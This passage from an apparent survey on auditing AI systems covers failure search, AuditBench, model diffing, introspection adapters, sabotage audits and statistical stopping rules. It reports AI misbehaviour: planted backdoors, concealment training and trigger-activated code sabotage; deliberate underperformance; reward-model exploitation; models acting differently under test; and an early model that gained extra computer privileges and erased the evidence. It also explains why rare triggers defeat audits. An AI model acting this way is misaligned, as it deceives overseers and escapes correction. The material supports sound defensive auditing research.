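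This adjustment reduces random variation, but it can't correct a surrogate that is wrong on average. Even with unlimited proxy tests, the proportion of variance removed is at most the square of the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 0.5 removes up to 25% of the variance, and one of 0.15 removes up to about 2%.

In each round, the method picks inputs that lie far from those already tested or between clusters of them. It keeps those whose estimated severity is above the threshold, divides them into groups and tests one from each group on the target. Parashar and colleagues tried the method on four tasks.

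| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's route through traffic | Playback that ignores the planner's choices | Simulation that responds to them |
| Lifting an object with a robot arm | One realistic simulator | Another with different visuals |
| Steering a four-legged robot | Physics simulator | The robot itself |
| Finding vehicles in road images | Synthetic copies of the scenes | Real images |

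The paper reports that its method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives, though most of the detailed counts show smaller gains. In the driving task, about 32% of the method's tests ended in failure at one severity level, while random testing stayed between 21% and 23% at every level. With the four-legged robot, 60% of the method's tests exceeded the lowest failure threshold, compared with 50% for BAMS, an earlier method that also uses a proxy. The method also found some of the most severe failures, while BAMS found none, but that comparison used only 30 tests per search and two repetitions.

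On the road images, 24% of tests found a failure at the lower of two severity thresholds when the search used the proxy. When the researchers replaced the proxy scores with the same number of extra surrogate predictions, the figure fell to 14%. The scores had a correlation of about 0.5 in this task. In the driving task, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, and the proxy helped little. A team can measure this correlation on a few dozen inputs before building a search around the proxy.

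Searching for varied failures can also mean finding fewer of them. When Parashar and colleagues removed the steps that spread out the tests in the road images, the share of tests that found a failure rose from 24% to 32%, but the failures were more alike, and the measure of their spread fell from 0.78 to 0.48. A team that only needs proof of a defect might accept less variety, but one that wants to repair every failure mode would not.

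### Searching for distinct failure modes

To reward variety directly, engineers can limit how much each failure mode adds to a search's score. PROBELLM, the work that adds error descriptions to its embeddings, proposes

Σ min(*n*ₖ, *m*),

where *n*ₖ is the number of failures found in mode *k* and *m* is the most that count. With *m* set to 5, a search that finds 40 examples of one mode scores 5. Another that finds three examples of each of four modes scores 12. The score is hard to optimise directly because nobody knows the modes until the search has found them, so Huang and colleagues use it only as a guide to the design of their method, ProbeLLM.

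ProbeLLM begins with questions from an existing benchmark and uses a language model to write new ones. In *Macro* search, it shows this model typical examples of what the search has covered and requires a question on a different topic. In *Micro* search, the model makes small changes to a question, such as replacing a name, to test whether a failure recurs. The model can search the web and run programs to establish the right answer.

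The method stores its questions in two trees, one for each kind of search, and adds a new question as a branch of an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, it computes

failures/tries + *β*√(ln *N*/tries),

where *N* is the number of tries at the question above. Suppose *N* is 20 and *β* is 0.5. A branch with six failures in ten tries scores 0.87, while one with a single failure in two tries scores 1.11. The method extends the second branch because two tries say little about how often it fails. It uses the same rule to choose between Macro and Micro search.

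When the search ends, ProbeLLM groups the failures by embedding. To describe each group, a language model reads some typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help show where the failure mode stops. Without them, the description might be too broad, such as "fails at chemistry".

Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. On Llama 3.1 8B, between 71% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced a wrong answer, depending on the benchmark. The range was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, two earlier methods. ProbeLLM also found more kinds of failure, which is more informative than its higher error rate. About 240 of Llama's failures on the existing benchmarks formed four clusters, while about the same number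 from ProbeLLM formed 19.

However, 37% of Llama's failures and about half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fitted no cluster. The number of clusters also depends on the program that forms them, although human reviewers found them coherent. The reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, so some of the apparent failures were probably mistakes in the test. Each question cost less than 10 cents, which makes it affordable to have a person check the failures that matter. The method needs questions with a definite answer, so it would suit refund terms but not complaints about the assistant's tone.

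### When simpler search works as well

*World models* predict how a scene will change after a robot or player acts. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary starting conditions or actions that led to very bad predictions. Their method, BasinLens, combines a Gaussian process with small edits to the worst inputs found so far. Each edit changes one field, such as the robot's starting position, to another permitted value.

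In the main experiment, a robot pushes a block towards a goal, and each search could test 64 of 12,016 possible set-ups. BasinLens found at least one prediction error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of searches. A standard search with a Gaussian process did so in 40.6% and random search in 10.9%. At that threshold, the gap between BasinLens and the standard search could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but it was clearer when Shi and colleagues averaged the results over 16 thresholds.

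A search like this tends to overstate what it finds, because it selects the highest scores and some are high by luck. Shi and colleagues therefore froze their list and tested it again with new random seeds. The 24 inputs with complete results had an average error of 1.311, only about a tenth higher than the 1.186 for the default starting position. Neighbouring inputs gave stronger evidence that the search had found weak regions and not just unlucky points. In another set of trials, inputs one small step away from the worst finds had an average error of 1.252, compared with 0.546 for inputs around randomly chosen ones.

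BasinLens did not always outperform simpler methods. When only one factor varied, the standard search found one of the worst 2% of inputs in 87.5% of attempts, and BasinLens did so in 86.7%. In a small set of combined factors, random search succeeded 82.8% of the time and the basic version of BasinLens 80.3%, though two modified versions reached 96%. In four tests on video games, where inputs were sequences of similar actions, random search or the standard search did best. Editing one field at a time seems most useful when the fields mean different things and affect one another. Shi and colleagues caution that the tasks and models also differed between these comparisons, so the structure of the inputs may not fully explain the results. A team can start by running random search alongside a more complex method, then drop whichever finds less.

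### Why the finds do not give a failure rate

When inputs are chosen to find failures, the share that fail depends on the search as well as on the system. If a search finds 80 wrong replies among 200, or 40%, a search with a better surrogate may find 60% next time even though the assistant hasn't changed. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about their starting conditions, which were all permitted but may rarely occur in use.

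The engineers can estimate a failure rate only if they know how they selected the inputs. If they drew all 200 at random from the two-order questions in the logs, and such questions make up 2% of requests, the 40% failure rate on them adds about 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Other kinds of request may add more. But if a surrogate chose the questions or a language model wrote them, even the 40% rate for two-order questions is unreliable. When every input has a known chance of selection, the engineers can correct for uneven selection by giving more weight to inputs that were less likely to be chosen. That doesn't work if the search always takes the highest-ranked inputs, because the others have no chance of selection.

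Estimating a failure rate well also requires a different division of labels. *Neyman allocation*, the standard method, gives each region labels in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. If 5% of requests fail 60% of the time and the rest fail 1% of the time, that 5% gets about a fifth of the labels. The engineers still have to weight each region's failure rate by its share of traffic, which gives an overall rate of 3.95%. Since nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates them from how much the meaning of a cheaper model's answers varies.

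Choosing inputs carefully can save a great deal of work when estimating a quantity. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) audited models for unequal performance between groups of people. One model scored comments for toxicity, and the audit estimated the gap between groups in how often the model scored a toxic comment above a harmless one. The method trains two small models that agree with the scores seen so far, one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the toxicity model on the comments where the two disagree most, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

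The method needed 144 queries on average to bring the error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups, but the researchers had deliberately given this model a large gap of about 0.14. For GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748. It was less accurate than ordinary sampling over roughly the first 100 queries. GPT-4.1-mini's real gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could still leave an auditor unsure whether the model treated men and women differently. The method also saves only queries, and repeatedly training its small models takes considerable computing time.

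## Finding hidden behaviour trained into a model

Engineers searching for inputs on which the refund assistant fails know what a failure looks like, and a judge can recognise one. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour doesn't know in advance what the behaviour is. Training may have left a model with a habit of flattering users, a bias towards one country's interests or a tendency to write sabotaged code whenever a certain phrase appears. Any single answer may look acceptable, so the auditor has to think of possible behaviours as well as test for them.

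Researchers measure how well auditors find hidden behaviour with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a behaviour into a model and another tries to identify it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often auditors miss the behaviour, which nobody can do with an ordinary model. In one early game, the model had learned to exploit errors in its *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that game found the hidden objective. But people who know the answer can't play again, so such games provide little evidence about which tools help.

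### One investigator or many

In 2025 Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. Working alone, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and had another agent merge their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

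That is less than ten independent investigators would achieve. If each succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of the ten would succeed 1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75% of the time, and four investigators would be enough to reach about 42%. Correlation between the runs doesn't explain the shortfall unless the investigators exchange information. They all start from the same state, so one investigator's failure doesn't make the next one's more likely, and the 13% already includes the effect of any mistake they tend to make on this model.

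The merging step is therefore the more likely cause. The merging agent may have to choose between one correct report and several plausible wrong ones. An inaccurate estimate of the single-investigator success rate could also explain the gap. If the true rate is 5.3%, ten investigators would reach 42% even with perfect merging. Counting how often at least one report contained the right answer before merging would distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic also warns that it developed the agents on the same game, so both success rates may be lower on other models.

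Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many conversations it flagged.

### AuditBench

A single game can't show whether a tool works on other behaviours or on models trained differently. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained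 the models not to admit the behaviour, some with only examples of evasive answers and others with a stronger method that also penalises confessions. They report that the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger method.

The investigator is a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and a judge model decides whether any of them is right. The investigator has 13 configurations: chat alone, or chat with one of twelve tools. It investigates each target model 16 times in each configuration, for 11,648 runs in total.

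Three of the tools change how the target produces text. *Text completion* has it continue a passage outside the chat format, *user sampling* has it write the user's message, and *prefilling* sets the opening words of its answer. In the scaffolded version of each tool, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and runs them at once. *Petri* is an automated auditor that holds long conversations with the target, and the investigator can read the 50 most worrying. Other tools read or alter the target's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text.

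| Tools available to the investigator | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and any one of the three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures come from the revised paper. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues had reported about 37% for chat alone and over 50% for the best tools.

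The comparison holds the investigator's own writing constant, but not the number of queries to the target. One call to a scaffolded tool can produce 100 answers, while a chat message produces one. Some of the advantage may come from asking more questions, so an auditor who pays for each query should measure success per query before choosing a tool. The scoring is also generous, because an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

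How the team trained the target mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the investigator do worse.

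### From evidence to a conclusion

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features listed one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a direct clue to the behaviour. Investigators still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and usually missed the cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

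Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and it exists partly because checking a hypothesis against evidence is much easier than thinking of the right one. Investigators also neglect useful tools, and never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled them. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from Petri such as self-preservation, which wasn't among the 14 behaviours. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults they didn't have.

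These results give auditors a reason to split the work between two agents. One can collect evidence with a fixed set of prompts, as the scaffolded tools do, and the other can propose explanations and test each one on fresh prompts. The auditor can then treat ten guesses as a shortlist and order them for inspection by probability and cost, like any other candidates.

### Choosing tools for the average or the worst case

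The tool with the best average may still miss some behaviours nearly every time. For example, a tool could average 86.6% over 14 behaviours and still miss one of them in every run. An auditor choosing a set of tools must therefore again choose between a good average and a good worst case.

Sheshadri and colleagues give counts across all four kinds of training for two behaviours, agreeing with users who are wrong and withholding information from users who might harm animals. With chat alone, investigators found the first behaviour in 17 of 64 runs and the second in 60. With Petri, they found the first in 41 and the second in 37. The totals are almost identical, at 77 and 78 out of 128, but the success rate for whichever behaviour was found less often was only 27% with chat alone, compared with 58% with Petri.

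Suppose an auditor can make two runs and needs only one to be correct. If the runs are independent, the chances of success are as follows.

| Two runs | Agreeing with users | Animal welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, twice | 46% | 99.6% | 73% |
| One with chat alone, one with Petri | 74% | 97% | 85.5% |
| Petri, twice | 87% | 82% | 84.6% |

The mixed pair has the best average. Running Petri twice lowers that average by less than one point but raises the chance of finding whichever behaviour is found less often from 74% to 82%.

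However, the runs are probably not independent. Both Petri runs would use the same 50 conversations, and the 64 runs cover four models, some easier to audit than others. In the extreme case, a tool always succeeds on some models and always fails on the rest, so a second run adds nothing. Running Petri twice would then find the two behaviours 64% and 58% of the time. The mixed pair finds each behaviour at least as often as the better of its two tools, so at least 64% and 94% of the time. Unless the auditor has checked that repeated runs succeed on different models, the mixed pair is the better choice for the worst case too.

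The same reasoning applies to the scaffolded tools. On document-trained models with weaker concealment, text completion found a bias against AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs, while chat alone found it in one. User sampling found a different behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, in 15 of 16 runs, and chat alone rarely found it. These two tools also have the highest overall averages, so on this evidence an auditor who has the budget to run both doesn't have to choose between the two aims.

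### The cost of a hidden trigger

The model that praises Anthropic's researchers behaves normally with everyone else. An investigator can see the behaviour in ordinary conversation only by mentioning Anthropic, and nothing in the model's other answers suggests doing so. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves how hard such a search can be.

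In the simplest case, there are *M* possible triggers, all equally likely, and each query shows for certain whether one of them is real. After *n* queries, the auditor has found the trigger with probability *n*/*M*. Otherwise she has to guess among the *M* − *n* that remain. Her chance of naming the right one is therefore

*n*/*M* + [(*M* − *n*)/*M*] × 1/(*M* − *n*) = (*n* + 1)/*M*.

If one of 1,024 possible triggers sets off the hidden behaviour, an auditor who tests one trigger per query needs 921 queries for about a 90% chance of finding it. Using earlier results to choose the next query doesn't help, because each query that fails to set off the behaviour rules out only one trigger.

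If the trigger only changes how often the behaviour occurs, each query gives less information. Let *p*₀ be the rate of bad answers without the trigger and *p*₁ the rate with it. The information in one sample, measured with natural logarithms, is

*β* = *p*₀ ln(*p*₀/*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₀) ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)].

The auditor has to spread *n* samples over *M* triggers, so an average trigger gets *n*/*M* of them and the evidence about it is at most *nβ*/*M*. Shihab and colleagues conclude that the number of samples must grow in proportion to *M*/*β*. Working through the constants in their proof gives a minimum of

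8*M*/(9*β*)

samples if the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss are to add up to no more than one third. This is only the price of detecting that some trigger exists.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible trigger phrases and the right one raises the rate of sabotaged answers from 2% to 50%. Then *β* is 0.595 and the auditor needs at least about 1,500 samples. If the phrase raises the rate only to 10%, the minimum is about 17,300. Practical methods need more, because testing many phrases creates many chances of a false alarm. A real search may also have far more candidates. If the trigger could be any two-word sequence from a 10,000-word vocabulary, there are 100 million candidates, and even the stronger effect would require about 150 million samples.

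The bound applies only if each query gives information about a single trigger. If a query could reveal any of *b* triggers, the minimum in the simplest case would fall to roughly *M*/*b*. Shihab and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that crosses an eight-by-eight grid by one of 3,432 equally short routes. An auditor can identify the route in 14 queries by asking which way the agent goes at each square along it, because each answer can eliminate many routes.

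### Tests that cover many triggers at once

An auditor can therefore avoid the bound by using one test that covers many triggers. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, can work this way. When investigators tried it on the Anthropic-praising model, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages contained the trigger, so the investigators didn't have to think of it themselves.

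None of the AuditBench tools that read the model's activations improved on chat for this behaviour, although one that describes activations in words found the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs. A likely reason is that these tools read activations from 50 general prompts. Activations depend on the input, so a prompt without the trigger may leave no trace of the behaviour. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee a shared test.

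*Model diffing* compares a model with an earlier version. It can help find a hidden trigger even when the trigger is absent from the prompt, because the trained weights have to contain whatever makes the model respond to it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method that finds the directions in the model's internal space to which later training made the model more responsive, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it points in those directions. One calculation therefore covers all triggers that consist of a single token. A trigger made of ordinary words in an unusual combination would presumably be harder to recognise in the ranking.

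*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on AuditBench. One subtracts the earlier version's weights from the new version's and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. The other compares the two versions' probabilities for each next token and exaggerates the difference while the model writes, which brings out words that the model would normally suppress. On document-trained models, the weight method did substantially better than earlier techniques, and the token method matched it. On conversation-trained models, the weight method did barely better than the baseline. Scaffolded text completion had also struggled on these models.

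*Diff Mining* (2026) also compares the two versions' token probabilities. For models with planted biases, one pass without any hint produced tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method can therefore shorten a list of hypotheses with little effort, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden biases. An auditor may not need specialised tools. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) that a language model asked to describe the differences did about as well as a method that analyses activations.

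Diffing has two requirements that an auditor can't always meet. She needs an earlier version of the model, although the method that exaggerates token differences can instead use the current model with a safety instruction. The earlier version must also be free of the defect, because the comparison doesn't reveal behaviour that both versions share.

Another shared test covers all triggers but only one behaviour, which the auditor has to guess. *Limited-parameter finetuning* trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on that behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that this brings out the behaviour more strongly in models that already have it, and that the test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Training too many parameters removes the difference, probably because any model can then learn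 the behaviour.

### Training a model to report its own behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to avoid both guesses. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one small add-on, or *adapter*, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new model trained from the same original. As with the fault dictionary at Morris, planting faults in advance takes a lot of work, but each later diagnosis takes little.

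The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter. The next-best tool scored 53% in the version of the results that Shenoy and colleagues used, but the revised figure for scaffolded text completion is 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller than it seemed. The adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter can also reveal a behaviour without revealing its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a secret code. In five attempts per model, it pointed to the right behaviour at least once for seven of the nine, but its descriptions never mentioned the code. That may be enough for an auditor deciding whether to release the model, but engineers trying to filter out the harmful requests would still have to find the code.

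The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. When a model has none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter still tends to make it claim one of them. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on two models trained to underperform deliberately, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. These models claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without that behaviour. An auditor should compare the rate of such claims with the rate in models known to be sound, and treat each claim as a hypothesis to test.

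The descriptions may also miss the underlying cause. On a reconstruction of the model from the bottled-water game, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the aim that connected them all, which was to please the reward model.

### From planted behaviour to unplanned defects

Auditing games show which of two tools finds more planted behaviours, but it is harder to tell from their success rates how well a tool would find a defect that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually from ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to behaviours that arose naturally.

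The error could also go the other way, because AuditBench models were trained not to admit their behaviour and most models with accidental defects were not. A model that flatters users because they rated flattering answers highly may describe the habit when asked. The researchers chose the 14 behaviours, so the list doesn't show which defects are common, and an average over it doesn't estimate the chance that an audit will find whatever is wrong with a particular model.

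Shenoy and colleagues provide some evidence on defects that were present from the start. They trained a new adapter on copies of each of two AuditBench models, so the hidden behaviour was present throughout, but the adapter was never trained to report it. With this adapter, the models described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Direct questions without an adapter had produced no admissions. The method still worked, but much less well, and this test also used planted behaviour.

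### Auditing models in use

Developers already use some of these tools before releasing a model. One is the *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of trained networks. The first describes a model's activations in words, and the second reconstructs the activations from the description, so a description scores well only if it preserves the information in them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts how researchers used one while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. This suspicious action was already in the record, and the descriptions of the model's activations helped to explain it by presenting it as an attempt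 to avoid detection.

Anthropic tested its audit procedure on five models, three of which were trained to be overt saboteurs. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and cleared the two harmless models. Someone labelling each model at random would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the test gives little evidence about whether the procedure would catch saboteurs that wait for a trigger.

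*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sabotage that nobody had planted. It put AI agents in 17 simulated jobs, including coding and research, that gave them an incentive to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what Lindner and colleagues call overeagerness, in which a model played a role too fully or pursued its goal too hard.

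They then used a second agent to vary the scenarios to find out what drove the misbehaviour. The rate usually fell close to zero when the scenarios were more realistic and had no hints that encouraged sabotage. This suggests that the original 2% to 3% largely reflected how the scenarios were written, not how often the models would sabotage ordinary work. The low rate in realistic scenarios is more reassuring, but only for models whose sabotage doesn't depend on a rare trigger. A model that sabotaged code only after a secret phrase would pass all 17 scenarios unless the phrase appeared in one of them.

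## When to stop, and what a clean result shows

When an audit stops finding defects, someone has to decide whether to release the system. How strongly a clean result supports release depends on how the auditor chose her test cases and whether she would have noticed a failure. The strength of that support is easiest to calculate if she draws the cases at random from those the system will encounter in use.

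### Random cases with no failures

If a defect shows on a fraction *f* of cases, *n* random cases all come out clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To bring this below 5%, the auditor needs about 3/*f* cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figures as 299 cases for a defect that shows on 1% of cases and 29,956 for one that shows on 1 in 10,000.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence after *n* clean cases. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts, so a clean run gives a limit of 0.57%. A model that fails once in 10,000 such requests would pass the whole set 95% of the time.

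Sampling alone is impractical for establishing very low limits on a failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. If programmers can prove that a program never fails outside a region containing 1% of its inputs, 30 million clean runs sampled from that region are enough.

The chance that a system is sound after a clean result depends partly on how common defects are in similar systems, so a 95% confidence level doesn't mean a 95% chance that the system is sound. Suppose 90% of similar systems have a defect that shows on 1% of cases, and the rest have none. After 299 clean cases, the chance that this system has the defect is still 31%. If only half of similar systems have it, the chance is 5%.

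*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies the formula to audits of people. It proposes that independent auditors at AI companies pick pieces of research, much of it written by AI, and ask the staff responsible to explain them without AI help. The table gives the number of audits needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure.

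| Share of audits that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a modest budget, are enough to expose a widespread loss of understanding. But a team that would fail 10% of audits has a 17% chance of passing all 17, and one that would fail 5% has a 42% chance. The table assumes that auditors choose the work at random and that failures are independent, which may not hold if one confused researcher is responsible for several pieces. It also slightly overstates how many audits a small team needs, because auditors never pick the same piece twice. If a team produced 40 pieces and would fail on ten of them, 13 audits would give a 99% chance of finding a failure.

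### What breaks the calculation

The test cases may differ from those in use. Suppose the refund assistant gives wrong terms in 5% of conversations about late returns, which make up 20% of real traffic but only 2% of the test. The failure rate in use is 1%, but 299 test cases would all pass 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the test matched real traffic. Without some known link between the two sets of cases, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in use.

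Kaur measured this gap by comparing two benchmarks, AdvBench and a similar one, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real messages. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. No large public collection of real attacks exists for a fairer comparison.

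Similar cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the engineers test ten paraphrases of each of 30 questions, they have 300 cases, but the paraphrases of a question tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 300 cases count as about 158 independent ones. If the paraphrases always agree, they count as 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result is as high as 9.5%.

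A judge that misses a fifth of wrong answers lowers the visible failure rate from 1% to 0.8%, which raises the number of clean cases needed from 299 to 373. If it always misses the same kind of wrong answer, more cases won't reveal that kind. A judge can also reject correct answers. If it rejects 2% of them, a perfect system would pass all 299 cases only 0.2% of the time, so a person has to check each reported failure.

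Finally, the system may behave differently when tested. If it recognises nine in ten test cases and behaves well on those, a 1% failure rate in use becomes 0.1% in the test, and the auditor needs 2,995 clean cases. If it recognises every test, or misbehaves only after a hidden trigger that no test case contains, no number of clean cases is enough.

### Changing the plan along the way

The calculation also assumes that the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance. Suppose the auditor wants to accept a system only if its failure rate is below 1%. The auditor could plan 299 cases and allow no failures, or plan 473 and allow one. Either plan would wrongly accept a system with a 1% failure rate about 5% of the time. But if the auditor plans 299 cases and extends the test to 473 whenever exactly one fails, still allowing only one failure in total, the chance of wrongly accepting that system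 rises to 7.6%. Every further extension would raise it again.

Most audits that search for failure modes also choose their cases in the light of earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, give a method that allows both kinds of change. They count a kind of input as a failure mode if it makes up at least a set share of all inputs, 5% in their experiments, and the system's accuracy on it is below a required level *q*. The method tests two opposed hypotheses:

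- The *model's hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system fails the audit.
- The *auditor's hypothesis* is that her way of choosing cases will lead her to a failure mode within a budget of *m* cases, and that she will keep sampling from failure modes after that. Rejecting it means that the system passes this audit.

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor bets against it with an imaginary stake of 1.

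1. She chooses a kind of input on which she expects failures, and an accuracy *b*, lower than *q*, to bet on.
2. She draws a case of that kind at random, and a judge grades the answer.
3. She multiplies her stake by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *q*) if the system failed and by *b*/*q* if it passed.
4. If the stake has reached 1/*α*, where *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm, she reports a failure mode. Otherwise she can continue, switch to another kind of input, change her bet or give up.

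Suppose the required accuracy is 0.8 and she bets on 0.5. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With *α* at 5%, she needs a stake of 20. Five failures in eight cases are enough:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Stake | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 15.3 | 9.5 | 23.8 |

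The threshold works because the auditor can't expect to gain from any bet if the system is right at least 80% of the time. If it is right exactly 80% of the time, each case multiplies her stake by 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1 on average, and if it is right more often, by less than 1. Her average stake therefore can't exceed 1, whichever inputs she chooses and whenever she stops. This means her chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, she could stop whenever she reached 20 and hold more than 1 on average. The argument requires her to place each bet before seeing the result and to count every case she draws.

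The auditor gives up little for this flexibility in the example, since a conventional test with eight cases fixed in advance would also need five failures. But a badly chosen bet can miss a failure mode. A bet on 0.5 tends to grow only if the accuracy is below about 66%, so it would usually miss a failure mode with 70% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust the bet as results come in. They also divide the stake among bets that begin at different cases, because an auditor may need a while to find the weak spot. Ten passes at the start would shrink an undivided stake to less than a hundredth of its original size, and she would have to win back the loss.

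### When an audit can declare a pass

To test her own hypothesis, the auditor reverses the bet, so she wins when the system passes. If she bets on an accuracy of 0.95, each pass multiplies her stake by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, and each failure divides it by four. Her stake reaches 20 after 18 passes in a row, or after 26 passes if the system also fails once.

She can start counting these cases only when she reaches the budget *m*. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, a valid test's chance of correctly declaring a pass is no higher than its permitted chance of wrongly declaring one. If *m* is 40 and the first 39 cases are clean, the auditor may find a failure mode at case 40, or she may never find one. The first 39 results can be identical either way, so no test can use them to tell which is true. She can, however, find a failure mode at any time. Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger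 budget for high-risk systems, or one that matches the number of cases a typical user might try.

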